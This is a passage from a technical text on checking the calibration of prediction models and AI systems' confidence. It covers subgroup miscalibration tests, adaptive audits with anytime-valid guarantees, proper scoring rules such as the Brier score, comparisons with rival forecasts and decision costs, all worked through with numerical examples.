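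The test gives a yes-or-no result, but later methods can also show where the errors are. The search for hidden regions by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar has a similar aim. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a random forest to predict the outcome itself. They group cases that the forest treats alike, then measure each group's average error on separate data. The confidence intervals are wide enough to hold for all the groups at once. A second set of groups, based on a simpler linear model, detects errors that vary with a single strong predictor.

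The method was applied to synthetic data modelled on a commercial score that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. After conversion into a predicted number of chronic conditions, the score was accurate on average, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few conditions for the sickest group, which contained a third of the records, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the four healthier groups. The predictions varied too little between healthy and sick patients, just as a model's confidence can vary too little between easy and hard questions.

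The groups depend on what predicts the outcome, so the method can miss errors related to something else. In simulations where the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, a grouping learned from the model's own errors located the error much better. This weakness disappears when confidence is constant. In example A, the residual is the outcome minus 0.85, so anything that predicts the residual also predicts the outcome.

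The method raises too many false alarms when cases are linked. In simulations where cases came from 150 units of unequal size, such as hospitals, and outcomes within each unit were related, it raised a false alarm in 9.1% of runs instead of the intended 5%. A group may also have no alarm because it contains too few cases to detect an error, so Modenesi and colleagues report how large an error the data can rule out.

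These methods fix the groups before testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose each group after seeing all earlier results. The auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system's accuracy in that group is below a required level. If every sufficiently large group meets that level, no method of choosing groups can make the bets profitable on average, so the usual limit on false alarms for e-values still holds.

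This tests accuracy instead of calibration, but the two are closely related for a system with constant confidence. In example A, the auditor could test whether accuracy is at least 85% in every group and, after seeing a few errors, concentrate on tickets in an unusual language. If those are the hard tickets and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 72%, about 54 of them would typically be enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. If the auditor never thinks to check language, the system may pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against calling a system robust because it passed a weak audit.

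### Proper scoring rules

Scores offer a way to compare forecasts without first deciding what kind of fault to look for. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The best-known rule for yes-or-no outcomes is the Brier score, (Y − p)², where lower is better. If the true probability is q, its expected value is

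$$E\bigl[(Y-p)^2\bigr]=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when p = q. The table compares the Brier score of example A with that of a system that gives equally accurate answers but states 98% in easy periods and 72% in hard ones.

| Confidence | Easy periods | Hard periods | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 85% | 0.0365 | 0.2185 | 0.1275 |
| Follows difficulty | 0.0196 | 0.2016 | 0.1106 |
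| Gap | 0.0169 | 0.0169 | 0.0169 |

The gap is 0.13², the variance of the true success rate around its average of 85%.

Dey and colleagues split the expected Brier score into three parts: randomness in the outcome that nobody could predict from the inputs, information about success that the confidence leaves out, and error in the stated confidence values. For A, these are 0.1106, 0.0169 and 0. Recalibration can reduce only the third part. In their example, a system is always 80% confident and is wrong on exactly the 20% of questions where it confuses minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is 0.16. That score comes entirely from the second part, because anyone who could recognise those questions could predict every error.

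A common score for numerical forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome will fall at or below each possible value. Its average is 0.597 in example B and 0.564 for a forecaster that knows the current spread.

A score alone is weak evidence of whether confidence is good. A's score is six times higher in hard periods than in easy ones, although its fault adds the same 0.0169 to both. Its overall score is 0.1275, and a faultless system would get the same score if every answer had an 85% chance of being right. Gneiting and Resin write the average score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. Both A and the faultless system have zero miscalibration, zero discrimination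 and an uncertainty of 0.1275. The recorded scores therefore can't show whether A could have separated easy tickets from hard ones.

### Rival forecasts

Detecting the gap requires a better forecast for the same cases, such as one from a small model trained on past tickets to predict whether the system's answer is right. If the small model's forecasts match the true success rates in example A, about 100 answers give an even chance of detecting the gap by comparing the two average Brier scores.

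Tsyplakov gives a more sensitive way to use the rival. If A's 85% were right every time, the rival's departures from it would be mistakes and would make the rival's score worse by a predictable amount. The evaluator can test whether that happens. For the Brier score, with p for the system's probability and r for the rival's, the condition simplifies to

$$E\bigl[(r-p)\,(Y-p)\bigr]=0.$$

This is the general condition with the difference between the two forecasts as the signal of difficulty. In example A, the difference is +0.13 in easy periods and −0.13 in hard ones. This is the period label times 0.13, so the test again needs about 29 answers.

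Strähl and Ziegel use rival forecasts in a similar way for numerical outcomes. They test whether a forecaster's PIT values depend on what the rival predicted. In simulations with 50 forecasts, they rejected the climatological forecaster 99.7% of the time when the rival was the ideal forecaster, and 5.1% of the time without a rival. When the rival's only advantage was information about the outcome's changing variance, the rejection rate was lower, at 16% with 50 forecasts and 53% with 200. A simpler test, which checked whether the rival's forecasts predicted the average of the normal scores, rejected only 13.5% of the time even with 5,000 forecasts. Knowing the variance helps predict the size of the scores but not their sign.

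Comparing a forecaster with a better one can also reveal faults that standard tests miss. In Tsyplakov's artificial series, each outcome almost determines the next. A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution passes ordinary PIT tests, but has an average log score 2.3 lower than one who knows the rule. Someone has to discover the rule before making this comparison.

Real language models leave useful information out of their confidence. Dey and colleagues trained predictors on the internal activations of four open models to estimate whether the models' answers to yes-or-no questions were correct. They compared each predictor with its closest approximation that used only the probability the model gave to its answer and ranked answers in the same order as that probability. The full predictors' Brier scores were 0.012 to 0.017 lower, similar to the gap in example A.

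Tsyplakov argues that anyone choosing among a fixed set of forecasts should take the one with the best average score and use tests to learn how to improve it. The theoretical reason is that a proper score can represent the payoff of someone who acts on the forecast. But each scoring rule represents particular decisions, and an operator may face a different one. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and sending a ticket to staff costs 0.10. With A's constant 85%, the company reviews every ticket, at 0.10 each. If confidence followed difficulty, it would accept the easy half and review the rest, at an average cost of 0.06. If a review cost 0.30, the company would accept every answer in either case, so better confidence would save nothing.

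Adjusting a model's confidence can also change many decisions while barely changing its score. When Dey and colleagues adapted one model's confidence to harder mathematics problems, its Brier score improved by 0.00008, but its highest confidence fell from just above 0.90 to just below it. Under a rule that accepts answers at 0.90 or more, the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.
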